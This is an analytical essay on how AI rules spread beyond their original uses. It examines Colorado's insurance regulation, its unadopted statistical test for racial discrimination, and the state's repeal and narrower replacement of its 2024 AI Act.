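# How AI rules written for one use spread to neighbouring uses, and what that does to oversight

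## How a rule's scope is set and how it spreads

Most rules on artificial intelligence (AI) start with a single use. A regulator worries about software that prices life insurance, ranks job applicants or matches fingerprints at a till, and writes duties for the firms that rely on it. Some years later the same duties apply to a neighbouring use. In 2023, for example, Colorado's insurance regulator wrote requirements for life insurers that use algorithms and outside consumer data, and in 2025 it extended them to car and health insurers. Scope expansion means applying an existing rule, or a close copy of it, to uses it did not originally cover.

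Regulators can extend a rule because of what they have learned from applying it. Officials who have spent two years reading life insurers' reports, for example, may know what to ask a car insurer. But extending a rule can also subject systems to duties that were not designed for them. This worry is greatest with general-purpose AI, meaning models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, that can do many different tasks and that firms can build into many products.

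### Four triggers

A rule's scope is the set of systems, uses and parties to which it applies. Legal definitions of AI do little to set it. Weitzel (2025), in *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, compared one hundred definitions from sixty-two jurisdictions and international bodies. A quarter of the jurisdictions had definitions loose enough to include a sundial, and another third did not define AI at all. In practice, a rule is limited by its trigger, the feature that brings a system under it. Lawmakers have mostly used four triggers: the system's use, the data it handles, its owner's sector and its technical power.

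The simplest way to set a rule's scope is by how a system is used. HB 1709, a bill that Texas legislators considered until March 2025, would have covered any AI system making decisions with a "material impact" on a consumer's access to jobs or to services such as banking and health care. Illinois instead sets duties by type of data, so a company that collects fingerprints has much the same duties whether it uses them for payments or time clocks.

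Bank supervisors' guidance covers a model because a bank runs it. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) explain why American law often regulates finance and insurance by company. Financial products change quickly, and a failure in a bank's own processes can suddenly make a safe product dangerous. A drug that has left the factory seldom becomes riskier because of what its maker does later, so drug law regulates individual products. Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate the largest AI developers as companies too, with a threshold such as $1 billion a year in AI research spending.

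Technical power usually means the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, set its threshold at 10^26 operations. Developers can easily know how many operations they used, but the number is only a proxy for what the model can do. In the month of the veto, OpenAI released o1, a model that improves when it gets more computing time to work on an answer, and a small version, o1-mini. Ball and Ramakrishnan judge that o1-mini would almost certainly have escaped the bill, although it beat many of the leading models at mathematics and coding. *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (2025) points out that software for allocating transplant organs needs little computing power but may still deserve intense scrutiny. The paper proposes combining several measures, giving more weight to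 training compute for providers (the parties that build or supply a system) and to the number of users for deployers (those that use it on customers, staff or the public).

The choice of trigger also affects how a rule spreads. The scope of a rule triggered by use mostly stays the same until somebody rewrites the rule or reads it differently. The scope of a data rule grows whenever a new product scans faces, and when a bank replaces a spreadsheet with a chatbot, the chatbot comes under the bank's supervisor without anyone having decided that it should. A computing threshold covers increasingly ordinary models as computing gets cheaper. Critics of SB 1047 raised this problem, and its sponsors responded by adding a second condition, a training cost of at least $100 million. The Center for Data Innovation, a technology think tank, points to two later attempts at a fix. The EU's AI Act lets the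 European Commission change the thresholds, while California's SB 53 requires only a yearly reassessment. The think tank expects the legal definitions to diverge.

### Four routes

Rules spread most visibly by amendment, because readers can compare the old and new texts. Many legislatures borrow their definition of an AI system from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. *Defining Technologies of our Time* (Adams, Bogen and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the OECD revised this definition after ChatGPT appeared, to make sure that it covered software that generates text and images, and that Colorado's 2024 AI Act adopted the newer version. The proposed federal Algorithmic Accountability Act needed no such revision, because its drafters had defined an "automated decision system" by the decision and not by the technology. A chatbot falls within that definition as soon as a firm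 uses it to make covered decisions. This saves legislators work, but it also removes an occasion for someone to ask whether the duties suit a chatbot.

An agency can also announce a new reading of a rule without changing its text. In February 2024 the US Federal Communications Commission ruled that a 1991 restriction on calls with an "artificial or prerecorded voice" covers AI-cloned voices. This route has become riskier for federal agencies since the Supreme Court's 2024 *Loper Bright* decision, which ended the practice of deferring to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. Congress may still expressly delegate the job of keeping definitions current to agencies, although Adams and colleagues conclude that it no longer can. *Loper Bright* also does not govern how state courts treat state regulators. The European Commission has more flexibility because it can reissue its guidelines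 on which models count as general-purpose without amending the Act. Lenhart, Adams and colleagues welcome this flexibility in *Lineage Entries* but doubt that it will be quick enough.

In litigation, a private party pushes to extend the rule. *Drift and conversion* (Hacker, Pierson and Thelen, 2015) retells the textbook case, the Sherman Act of 1890. Congress passed the Act to break up business trusts "in restraint of trade". Corporations then persuaded federal courts that union organising also restrained trade, and the law came to be used against labour. A judge in such a case decides whether the statute applies, but normally cannot redesign its duties for the new target.

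Rules can spread from one legislature to another through copying. Adams and colleagues traced nearly every legal definition of AI to one of four originals. They found that drafters reuse these definitions, whole or in combination, even when the new law has a quite different purpose, and with little awareness of the assumptions they carry over. The oldest of the four, from a 2018 defence act, was written to give the US Department of Defense a common vocabulary for planning and budgets, not to set employers' duties to job applicants.

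It is harder to say how much copying goes on. In *Using AI to Make Sense of AI Policy*, Pham, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues (2026) searched 1,804 state and federal bills, introduced between January 2023 and mid-April 2025, for sentences from three model bills. One reportedly came from Workday, a maker of human-resources software, one from the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, and one from the American Legislative Exchange Council, a conservative group that drafts state laws. They counted a bill as highly similar to a model if at least ten of the model's sentences had a close match in it. Twelve bills met that test for the Lawyers' Committee text, nine for Workday's and four for the Council's, so at most 25 of the 1,804 bills were highly similar to any of the models. Four of the twelve date from 2023, and the Lawyers' Committee released its model only that December, so it may have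 borrowed from some of those bills.

The count excludes copying between state bills, which may well be more common. Ball and Ramakrishnan found the framework of Texas's HB 1709 in proposals from at least a dozen states. Copies also leave out parts of the original. The federal AI Civil Rights Act of 2024 follows the Lawyers' Committee model almost sentence by sentence but omits the model's entire title on data security.

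### Drift, conversion, layering and two kinds of creep

When people say a rule has "drifted" into a new field, someone has nearly always pushed it there, by layering or conversion. Layering adds new provisions while the old ones stay in place, as in Colorado's insurance amendment. Conversion redirects an unchanged rule to a new purpose, as with the Sherman Act. Political scientists use "drift" for nearly the opposite. Hacker and colleagues define policy drift as a change in a rule's effect that happens because the world changes while the rule stays the same. The US minimum wage, for example, is not linked to inflation, so it loses value each year that Congress leaves it alone, and those who want it lower need only block the update.

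AI law also has true policy drift. A fixed threshold of 10^26 operations is like a minimum wage that isn't adjusted for inflation, except that its scope can become too wide and too narrow at once. Falling computing costs can bring more models above the threshold than it was meant to cover, while developers can find other ways to make models capable without crossing it.

These processes are hard to tell apart in practice. Rocco and Thurston (2013) complained in *From metaphors to measures* that the concepts had come without clear empirical indicators. For AI rules, it is mostly enough to ask whether the text changed and, if not, whether an identifiable agency or court announced a new reading. If neither happened, something outside the rule must account for the new effect. Copying, which researchers call policy diffusion, fits none of the three concepts because the original rule stays as it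 was.

The term "function creep" refers to changes in a technology's use, not in a rule's scope. Koops (2021), in *The concept of function creep*, defines it as an "imperceptibly transformative", and therefore contestable, change in what a data-processing system properly does. Ordinary growth does not qualify. Critics use the term to argue that an apparently smooth extension has become something different in kind. An essay from the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, objects that this treats the normal case as an exception, because the possibility of new functions is a core feature of algorithmic systems. The objection is strongest for general-purpose AI, which has no single proper activity to creep from.

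Function creep can create a need for scope expansion, depending on how the original rule is written. If an employer buys fingerprint readers for its doors and later uses them to dock pay for lateness, a rule on fingerprint data would cover both uses from the start, but a rule on building security would have to be extended to cover the second.

The British complaint of "regulatory creep" was about regulation, or compliance with it, that goes "beyond the original source of authority or intention". That was the working definition of the government's Better Regulation Task Force, as given in a minister's written answer to Parliament (Hansard, 2004). Its report that autumn blamed over-zealous interpretation by regulators and industry bodies. Amble (2004) reported in *Regulation* that the task force's chairman singled out banks that kept asking long-standing customers to prove who they were, although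 the money-laundering rules required checks on new customers only. The banks had extended the rules themselves, out of caution, without any action by a legislature, agency or court.

In *Regulatory Creep* (2004), an issue of the London School of Economics magazine Risk&Regulation, Clive Jones argued that the debate relied on stories people liked too much to check and considered only the regulated business's side. He thought that formal responsibilities leave gaps, and that a regulator may need to interpret its brief creatively to deal with new problems. His argument and the task force's complaint are early versions of the two ways of judging scope expansion in AI.

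### What the older tools take for granted

Developers build and test task-specific AI for one defined task, such as scoring loan applicants. They gather past cases with known outcomes and adjust the model until it reproduces those outcomes. To train a general-purpose model, developers instead hide words in an enormous body of text and train the model to fill the gaps, a method called self-supervision because the text supplies its own answers. In the process, the model forms an internal representation that can later be used for tasks it wasn't trained for.

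*Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) argues that regulators spent a decade making tools for task-specific AI, and that these tools depend on features that general-purpose AI lacks. Its clearest example is a New Mexico bill, HB 60, whose definition of AI includes chatbots because it covers systems that generate "content" as well as decisions and predictions. The bill would also require disclosure of who owns the datasets and which "factors in the data" produced an output. A credit-scoring model has such factors, perhaps income and missed payments, but a language model has no comparable list. New York's A6453-B has the reverse problem, since its definition centres on predictions and decisions, yet its provisions against the theft of model weights plainly concern generative systems.

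Wang and colleagues compare task-specific systems with general-purpose models as targets of regulation. Task-specific systems mostly help someone make decisions about people, such as who gets a job, a loan or a tenancy. They raise common concerns about fairness, transparency and accountability, so one set of guardrails makes sense across many sectors. A general-purpose model can screen tenants too, but it can also write children's stories, draft legal documents and produce computer code, where the risks are unsuitable content, invented citations and security holes. These uses share the model's technical properties but no regulatory objective, so rules for the model itself tend to be based on its size or training compute and end up broad but shallow. For example, a compute threshold can cover a harmless climate model and miss a misinformation bot that took little compute to train.

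The contrast is most concrete in testing. To test a loan-scoring model, an evaluator sets aside cases with known outcomes, runs the model on them and counts the errors. The model has one task and a known kind of input, so the test has a clear target and clear bounds, and another evaluator with the same data can reproduce it. Audit and impact-assessment laws implicitly rely on tests having these properties. A general-purpose model has no single task to test, so evaluators measure broad capabilities such as reasoning, often with multiple-choice questions that look little like real work. Firms then fine-tune the model (train it further on their own material) or instruct it differently, which changes how it behaves. Wang and colleagues conclude that a test of the model alone, of the kind SB 1047 would have required before release, cannot reliably show where harm will occur.

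That conclusion holds better for some harms than for others. Whether a model treats job applicants unfairly depends heavily on how an employer uses it, while its ability to explain how to make a pathogen depends much less on the customer. Wang and colleagues partly allow for this by accepting rules based on technical properties as a last resort, when rules on use are impractical, the danger is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology, and the benefits outweigh the costs. Catastrophic misuse is one of their examples.

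The legal questions change as well. Regulators of task-specific AI mainly applied discrimination, privacy and due process law. General-purpose models raise questions about copyright disputes over both training data and outputs, defamation through invented facts, fraud using cloned voices, and possible help with chemical or biological weapons. Each field has its own doctrines and experts, so an agency's skill at bias audits helps it little with a libel complaint.

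General-purpose models can also have longer supply chains. The developer of a task-specific system usually works closely with the customer, and both can foresee what might go wrong. A general-purpose model may pass from its developer to a firm that adapts it, to another that builds it into a product, and then to the business that uses it. Liability generally depends on whether the harm was foreseeable, which is why telephone makers are not liable for crimes that people plan by phone. American product law has a doctrine for suppliers of components, but it depends on being able to tell the component from the finished product. A fine-tuned model has no such clear division, so courts would have to work out who changed what, which would be slow and expensive. Wang and colleagues still do not excuse the developers, who are few and powerful and control what they release.

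Their main recommendation is to regulate uses and consequences. Ball and Ramakrishnan distrust that approach because of HB 1709. The bill defined a decision as anything that could materially affect access to a service or opportunity, and its definition of AI included general-purpose tools. A company might have needed an impact assessment and a risk plan to advertise a vacancy on social media, where an algorithm picks who sees the post, or to draft the advert with a chatbot. This is a worst-case reading, and Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that a court might reject it as absurd. The two papers are closer than they look, since Ball and Ramakrishnan write about the novel dangers of the most advanced systems and set narrow ones aside, and both papers regard computing thresholds as poor proxies. They disagree about ordinary uses of general-purpose tools, which task-specific rules are now expanding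 to cover.

### Signs of competence and signs of mismatch

One hypothesis is that expanding a rule's scope builds regulatory competence, a regulator's proven ability to find, judge and correct problems in the systems it oversees. Another is that expansion produces mismatch, where a duty assumes something that the newly covered system or party lacks, so firms either cannot meet the duty or meet it without effect. Both can be true of one rule, since an agency may get better at enforcing a duty that makes little sense for half the systems subject to it.

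Four kinds of evidence would support the claim that a regulator is competent. First, it revises its rule because of what it saw under the old version. A revision that follows only from lobbying does not count. Second, its inspections find faults. An empty record is ambiguous, because it could equally mean that the industry behaves well or that inspectors miss faults. Third, firms complete the tests the rule requires, which can be checked by comparing the number of tests with the number of firms required to run them. Fourth, the regulator reuses its tools, such as a reporting form, a test method or trained staff, in the new field. Alone, this is the weakest evidence, because mismatch also begins when a form moves unchanged from one use to another.

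Several signs show that a rule doesn't fit a use it covers. The clearest is a duty no one could meet, such as listing the factors behind a sentence a chatbot writes, under New Mexico's bill. More often, firms meet the duty only on paper. The British task force warned in 2004 that businesses come to concentrate on demonstrating compliance instead of on the outcome. Another sign is harm that the duty doesn't address, as when a rule requires a bias audit but the tool's actual failing is that it makes things up.

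The remaining sign is a duty on a party that lacks the information to carry it out. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) traces this to laws that leave unclear where a model ends and the system around it begins, an ambiguity that leads to misplaced obligations, duplicate burdens and gaps in enforcement. Deployers often cannot see how a model works, and developers may not know how it is used after release. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) cites a 2024 index of fourteen large developers in which the average score for openness about downstream impact was 15%, the lowest of any area. Reticence surely explains some of that, but developers who let anyone download their models may have no good way to track how they are used.

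## Insurance and consumer decisions in Colorado

Colorado has tried twice to widen its rules on automated decisions about consumers. The state's insurance regulator extended its governance rules for life insurers to car and health insurers. The legislature passed an act with similar duties for hiring, lending, housing and several other fields, then repealed it before it took effect. The insurance rules remain, but they refer to a statistical test for discrimination that the regulator has not yet adopted.

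### One statute, applied line by line

Colorado's *Senate Bill 21-169* (2021) barred insurers from discriminating unfairly by race, religion, sex, disability and several other characteristics. Legislators were most concerned about external consumer data, such as credit scores, social media habits, home ownership and court records, which insurers use to supplement the traditional facts about an applicant. None of these data record race, but each kind may vary with it, so a model that uses them to set prices can charge one racial group more.

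Under the act, using data or a model is unfair discrimination if the data or model correlates with a protected characteristic, its use leads to a disproportionately negative outcome for the group, and that outcome exceeds the "reasonable correlation" with the insurance practice, including losses and costs. Under this definition, a higher average price for one group is unlawful only if the gap is larger than the group's claims and costs can reasonably explain.

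The duty to test applies more narrowly than the ban on discrimination. It depends on the software owner's sector and the data used, regardless of how sophisticated the software is. An insurer must test a simple formula that includes a credit score, but not an elaborate model that uses only an applicant's own answers and medical history.

The act covered nearly every kind of personal insurance from the start, along with small business policies costing up to $10,000 a year. It left out title insurance, surety bonds and larger commercial policies. The insurance commissioner had to write the detailed rules separately for each type of insurance, after public meetings with insurers, agents and consumer representatives. The legislature had therefore planned for and authorised the later extension of the rules to car insurance. In the month the law passed, the Consumer Federation of America (2021)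 welcomed it as a way to make car insurance prices fair.

### What the regulator copied, adapted and dropped

The Colorado Division of Insurance's Regulation 10-1-1 first took effect for life insurers in November 2023. In August 2025 the Division adopted the *Amended Regulation 10-1-1*, which has applied to private car insurers and health plans since 15 October 2025.

Most of the duties are identical for all three. The board of directors, or one of its committees, must oversee how the company uses external data and the models that rely on it. A standing group from departments such as legal, actuarial and data science must govern them day to day. The company must keep an inventory of every such data source and model, with version numbers, purposes and outputs, and must record why it makes any material change. It must also watch for model drift, the gradual loss of accuracy as conditions change.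 (This is a different thing from the policy drift of the previous section.)

An insurer that buys data or a model from a vendor remains responsible for all of these duties, but the vendor may send documents directly to the Division. This is a sensible approach where deployers cannot inspect the tools they use, since a vendor may be willing to show a regulator what it would not show a customer.

Each insurer files a yearly report of no more than ten pages, and an officer signs to attest that the company complies. A company that cannot attest must submit a plan to correct the problem. Insurers that use no external data must attest to that instead.

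The statute protects a long list of characteristics, but the regulation requires insurers to build a framework that checks for unfair discrimination only "with respect to race."

The Division adapted the definition of external data to each line of insurance. For car insurers it added telematics, the data on location, speed and driving that a vehicle sends back to the insurer. For life insurers, a person's occupation counts as external data only if it has no direct relationship to illness or death. The lists of external data for car and health insurers omit occupation, although the statute includes it. Since these lists are only examples, a car insurer that prices by occupation is probably still covered by the rules.

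For health insurers, the definition of external data excludes a patient's medical records, which a health plan could hardly work without. But the exclusion also limits the one duty that the Division wrote specially for health plans. When external data, or a model that uses it, informs a decision to refuse or modify a request for treatment, a health-care provider acting for the insurer must bear ultimate responsibility for the decision. A system that reads only the patient's records and the plan's coverage criteria appears to fall outside this duty, even if it recommends refusing treatment. A rule triggered by external data suits the pricing of life and car policies, where the worry is that such data will stand in for race. It fits treatment decisions less well, because software can go wrong there using ordinary medical data.

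The Division also dropped or narrowed some of the requirements in its December 2024 draft, according to the law firm Debevoise's *Colorado Approves Extension of AI Regulation to Health and Auto Insurers* (2025). The draft would have made insurers explain to consumers how external data or a model was used in an adverse decision. The final text instead requires insurers to give people the information they need "to take meaningful action", which they may do through their existing appeal procedures. The Division also dropped a duty to document checks that vendors' products were used as intended, and it limited the health-care provider's responsibility to refusals and modifications, so approvals are no longer covered.

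The most important duty dropped was to evaluate external data for bias, unrepresentativeness and poor quality, and to document the results. The final text has a vaguer requirement for policies to ensure that data is "credible, relevant, and appropriate" for its purpose. The dropped duty would have given insurers a concrete way to address bias while they waited for the Division's test.

It is hard to tell how much the Division had learned from life insurers when it published the draft amendments on 6 December 2024. The first full annual reports had come due five days earlier, so only the shorter progress reports of June 2024 can have influenced the draft much. But the Division's guidance on the first car and health reports repeats its earlier advice to life insurers nearly word for word, including the suggested headings (Colorado Division of Insurance, 2024). Debevoise judged that the amended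 rules would require little extra work from life insurers.

Outsiders cannot settle the question from the reports, because the 2021 statute makes them confidential. The commissioner may publish aggregated data but does not have to. The statute also required the Division to tell legislators each year about its rules and any resulting changes in insurance rates, but that requirement expired on 1 July 2025, a few months before the extension took effect.

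### A duty without its test

Under Regulation 10-1-1, insurers must correct unfair discrimination that they detect through "quantitative testing requirements established by the Division". They must also describe the tests in their annual reports. The Division has drafted such requirements only for life insurance. It released the draft, *Concerning Quantitative Testing of External Consumer Data and Information Sources*, in late September 2023.

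Under the draft, an insurer would first estimate the race or ethnicity of everyone who had applied since it began using external data. It would then fit a logistic regression, a statistical model for yes-or-no outcomes, to see whether Hispanic, Black, and Asian or Pacific Islander applicants were refused more often than White ones. The insurer could control for policy type, amount of cover, age, gender and tobacco use. If the difference was statistically significant and was at least five percentage points, the insurer would have to investigate further. A similar regression would compare premiums per $1,000 of cover, with a threshold of 5% above the average.

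The insurer would look for the cause of a gap by fitting its model twice, with and without estimated race, and comparing the weight on each external variable. If the weight on a credit score falls when the model includes estimated race, part of the score's apparent predictive power came from its correlation with race. Under the draft, any difference in a variable's weight would have counted as unfair discrimination, and the insurer would have had to fix it immediately.

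This last step was too blunt because it would have failed almost any external variable that reached it. Adding a correlated variable to a regression nearly always changes the other weights at least slightly. The draft also contained no comparison with deaths or claims, although the statute's definition depends on whether losses explain the gap. The American Academy of Actuaries (2023) supported the initiative and made suggestions about the test's design.

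Insurers would have submitted their first test results in April 2024. But that June the life insurers' trade association presented its own version of a testing rule, according to the law firm Willkie (2025), and the Division had still not adopted one in September 2025. Life insurers meanwhile asked how to describe tests that did not exist, and in October 2024 the Division told them to leave the description out of that year's reports. *Revised Bulletin No. B-10.004* (2025) extended this advice to the December 2025 reports but required a description in later ones.

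The Division then withdrew that deadline by reissuing the bulletin on 10 June 2026. According to ResourcePro's *Colorado Amended Bulletin B-10.004*, life, car and health insurers need not describe any tests until the Division adopts testing rules for their line. All their other duties still apply, so car and health insurers' first annual reports, due on 1 July 2026, still had to cover their boards, inventories and vendors. Nearly three years after the regulation first took effect, no insurer had yet been required to complete any of the tests it refers to.

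The Division may have been learning despite the delay. In 2025 it prepared a data call, a request for detailed figures from car insurers, to help it develop a testing rule for them. This is better evidence of growing competence than the reused reporting forms, because the Division was collecting facts about the new field before writing a test for it. The replies also show why the Division could not simply copy the life insurance draft. In *Feedback on the Template and Requested Data for the Colorado Data Call* (2025), the American Academy of Actuaries insisted that nobody can identify unfair discrimination from premiums without looking at losses.

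Matching premiums to losses is difficult in car insurance. A six-month policy sold on 1 July can produce claims after a data request's cut-off date of 31 July, so the data would include the premium but not all of the losses. Cover for injuries, collisions and theft may each use different pricing factors, and one policy may include several cars and drivers. Pricing factors can also look different when their effect is the same. An insurer that multiplies the price by 0.8 for drivers with some favourable trait and by 1 for the rest creates the same relative difference in price as an insurer that uses 1 and 1.25, but a regulator comparing the published factors would see a discount at the first company and a surcharge at the second.

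### Estimating race from a name and an address

Insurers seldom know their customers' race, and the 2021 statute does not require them to ask. The draft test therefore estimated race from surname, first name and place of residence. It used Bayesian Improved First Name Surname Geocoding (BIFSG), a method that the Division attributes to the RAND Corporation, a research institute.

The calculation starts with the surname. Suppose that 30% of people with an applicant's surname belong to a particular group. The odds of membership are 0.3 to 0.7, or about 0.43. Now suppose that the applicant's first name is twice as common inside the group as outside it, and that group members are twice as likely as other people to live in the applicant's neighbourhood. If the clues are independent of one another once race is known, the last two combine into a likelihood ratio of 4 to 1. The updated odds are the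 old odds multiplied by this ratio:

0.43 × 4 ≈ 1.71

Dividing the odds by one plus the odds gives the probability, 1.71 / 2.71, or about 0.63. The applicant probably belongs to the group, but there is a 37% chance that they do not.

Debevoise objects in its note for insurers that the method "introduces a significant error rate into the analysis", which is clearly true for individuals. The draft made the problem worse by calling for "dummy variables", which take the value one or zero. An applicant with a probability of 0.63 would presumably count as a full member of the group, and the data would no longer show the uncertainty. The draft also had only four categories, with none for Native Americans or people of mixed race.

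Errors in labelling applicants by race could help insurers. Suppose an insurer approves 90% of White applicants and 83% of Black applicants, a gap of seven points. Suppose also that 37% of the people the method labels Black are in fact White, that everyone it labels White is White, and that the mistakes are unrelated to approval. The approval rate for the group labelled Black would be about 85.6%, and the measured gap would be 4.4 points. That is below the five-point threshold, so the insurer would not have to investigate the real gap.

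Other errors can exaggerate a gap. Because the method uses neighbourhoods, it may tend to label Black applicants in mostly White areas as White. If those applicants are also richer and easier to insure, the group labelled Black will look worse off than Black applicants really are. An insurer could measure such errors on a sample of customers who volunteer their race, but the draft did not provide for this. In its letter, the Academy recommended making the field for race estimates optional in car insurance, because companies are unlikely to hold such estimates already and may hesitate to share them.

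### The broader act and its repeal

While the Division was writing rules for one line of insurance after another, the legislature passed a law on consumer decisions in general. Governor Jared Polis signed *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024), known as the Colorado AI Act, on 17 May 2024, "with noted reservations" according to the law firm Manatt's *CO Enacts "High-Risk" AI Law Regulating Deployers and Developers*. The act did not amend the insurance statute, but it imposed similar duties, including a risk-management programme, documentation and checks for discrimination. It applied according to a system's use, covering any AI system that made, or was a substantial factor in making, a "consequential decision" about education, employment, lending, essential government services, health care, housing, insurance or legal services.

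The act required providers, which it calls developers, and deployers to take reasonable care to protect people from discrimination by these systems. Deployers also had to assess each system's impact every year and within 90 days of a substantial change. Companies with fewer than fifty employees were exempt from these assessments if they met certain conditions. If the attorney general sued, companies that had followed the steps listed in the act would be presumed to have taken reasonable care.

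None of this ever applied. In August 2025 legislators moved the starting date from February to 30 June 2026. The AI company xAI then challenged the act in federal court. The court temporarily blocked enforcement on 27 April (Scace 2026, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*). The attorney general, Phil Weiser, confirmed that he would not enforce the act while its replacement was pending, according to the law firm Lowenstein. The firm also mentions a Trump administration executive order challenging state AI laws. Legislators introduced the replacement on 1 May and Polis signed it on 14 May, according to the tracking site FastDemocracy (*Automated Decision-Making Technology*, 2026).

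The new law, Senate Bill 26-189, takes effect on 1 January 2027. xAI's lawsuit could still delay it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

| | 2024 act, repealed | 2026 act, from January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | AI that makes a consequential decision or is a substantial factor in it | Technology that processes personal data and materially influences a consequential decision |
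| Discrimination | Providers and deployers must take reasonable care to prevent it | No new duty of care; existing discrimination law applies, and courts divide the fault between provider and deployer |
| Risk programme and impact assessments | Deployers must have both | None |
| Discrimination discovered later | Company must tell the attorney general within 90 days | No duty to report |
| Notice before a decision | To the consumer | To the consumer, but a prominent public notice is enough |
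| After an adverse decision | Principal reasons, correction of data, and an appeal with human review if technically feasible | Within 30 days, a plain account of the tool's role; on request, correction of data and human review if commercially reasonable |
| Legal services | Covered | Not covered |

Businesses had objected mainly to the breadth of the risk-management duties and to the impact assessments, according to the law firm Lathrop GPM. Nobody had yet had to complete an impact assessment under the act, so the objections were about expected costs and legal risk, and the attorney general's office gained no experience of reading assessments. Legislators had been trying to revise the act since it passed, and the replacement had support from both parties, as CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* reported.

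PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) presents the new law as a turn from the technology towards the real-world outcomes of AI systems, which is only partly right. People who suffer discrimination can still sue under existing law, and the new act voids contract clauses that would make a provider or deployer pay for the other's discrimination. But the repealed duties were the ones that made companies look for discriminatory outcomes before anyone complained. The remaining rules mostly help individuals find out that a machine was involved and contest the result. An applicant who receives a notice can correct a wrong address or income figure, but cannot tell from one refusal that a system refuses a whole group too often.

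The 2026 act also gives the attorney general little money or staff to enforce it. Legislators appropriated $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work would take 0.4 of a full-time post. Before suing, the attorney general must usually give a company sixty days to cure the violation, where a cure is possible. From January 2028 until the requirement lapses in 2030, the office must report each year how many cases it has filed and how many companies failed to cure in time. These reports will give the public enforcement figures that the insurance rules do not provide.

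The attorney general must adopt rules on disclosure and human review by the day the act takes effect, and in October 2026 they were still in draft. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) complained on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, that companies had too little time, and asked for at least twelve months after the final rules. The attorney general had promised to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations", but Crenshaw replied that this statement is not binding and does not define those words. The Chamber also wanted a narrower reading of when a tool "materially influences" a decision. By contrast, EPIC, a privacy organisation, joined the Consumer Federation of America and the children's advocacy group Fairplay in urging stronger rules.

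### Insurers and general-purpose tools under the two acts

Both acts list insurance among the decisions they cover, but largely leave insurers to the Division. The 2024 act treated an insurer as fully compliant if it was subject to the 2021 statute and any rules under it. The same applied to the provider of an AI system that an insurer used. Banks had a comparable exemption if their supervisors examined them under equivalent rules on AI. The 2026 act keeps the clause for insurers but limits it to "the practice of insurance", so an insurer that screens job applicants with software has the same duties as any other employer. It also lets the insurance commissioner write rules on what insurers must tell consumers, the subject on which the Division had retreated in 2025.

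Deferring to the specialist regulator makes sense where that regulator has written equivalent duties. Colorado's insurance regulator has done so for only some lines of insurance. The 2021 statute covers home insurance, for example, but Regulation 10-1-1 does not. On a plain reading, both acts treat a home insurer as compliant even though no rule requires it to keep an inventory of models or give its board oversight of them. This is because the exemption depends on the scope of the statute, which is broader than that of the regulation imposing the duties. Title insurers, which the 2021 statute excludes, do not get the exemption and will have to explain adverse decisions under the 2026 act.

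General-purpose AI was harder to write rules for. The 2024 act's definition of AI covered chatbots, but the act excluded technology that answers questions in natural language if a usage policy forbade discriminatory or harmful content. The exclusion did not apply if the chatbot was a substantial factor in a consequential decision. An employer who asked a general chatbot to rank job applicants would therefore have been deploying a high-risk system, and would have had to complete an impact assessment for a tool that its provider had not built for any particular task.

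The 2026 act deals with this more carefully. It excludes a chatbot if nobody has marketed, configured or intended it for consequential decisions and its usage policy forbids that use. It also excludes tools that an individual uses only to summarise, translate or draft material for human review, and spreadsheets, unless they contain machine learning or a language model. Legislators removed advertising and marketing from the list of consequential decisions, which rules out, for Colorado, the worst-case reading of Texas's HB 1709 that worried Ball and Ramakrishnan.

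Providers have duties only when they sell or design a tool for consequential decisions, or learn that a customer is using it as intended for such decisions. If a firm builds a general-purpose model into a hiring product without the model maker's knowledge, the firm takes on the provider's duties and the model maker has none. A deployer must pass on details of the tool only if it has received them from the provider. These clauses avoid imposing duties on parties that lack the information to meet them. But they also let a model maker stay outside the act by forbidding a use in its policy, even if some customers go ahead anyway. Those customers would still have to provide notices and human review, though no provider would have to give them the documentation to do so properly.

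The new act still requires that a person who reviews a decision be able to understand "the principal factors used to generate the output", a duty that fits general-purpose models badly for the same reason as New Mexico's HB 60. A language model that has ranked fifty CVs can produce a fluent explanation, but that explanation is a further output and might not describe how the model produced the ranking. Colorado's version is milder than New Mexico's because the reviewer must also weigh the primary evidence and may not default to the system's answer. An employer could comply by having someone read the CVs afresh, which would protect the applicant without explaining the model.

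### What other insurance regulators took up

Vincent Plymell, an assistant commissioner at Colorado's Division of Insurance, told a reporter that it was the first in the country to go so far (InsuranceNewsNet, 2023). Other regulators have since adopted the governance duties more readily than the prescribed test.

The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), through which state regulators draft common texts, adopted a model bulletin on AI in December 2023. A state that issues it reminds insurers that existing law covers decisions made with AI and tells them to keep a written programme for governing their AI systems. The bulletin applies to AI systems whether or not they use external consumer data. It encourages insurers to test for bias but lets them choose the method.

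New York's financial regulator followed in July 2024 with Circular Letter No. 7, on underwriting and pricing. The regulator borrowed Colorado's concept of external consumer data and expects insurers to test for discrimination but, like Colorado, lets them choose among statistical methods. New York is stricter about explanations. According to Debevoise, an insurer there must give a rejected customer details of all the information behind the decision, including its source, whereas Colorado requires only information that helps the customer act.

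The NAIC has also been piloting a tool to help regulators evaluate insurers' use of AI, and it widened the pilot in September 2026, according to Law360's *NAIC Expands Insurer AI Evaluation Pilot To Machine Learning*. If the tool works, examiners in states with small insurance departments could use questions that examiners in other states have already tried.

Connecticut has gone further. In September 2026 it announced regulations on AI in state employees' health plans (Golvala 2026, *CT announces AI regulations for state employee health plans*). In December its insurance department proposed that insurers test the AI they use in underwriting and claims on an ongoing basis, and that they have a way to halt unauthorised actions by AI (Rodriguez 2026, *Connecticut proposes ongoing testing of AI in underwriting and claims*). Regulation 10-1-1 does not require a way to halt AI, because it was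 written for models that score people, such as credit-scoring models, which take no actions that would need to be stopped.

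## Hiring tools in New York City and Illinois

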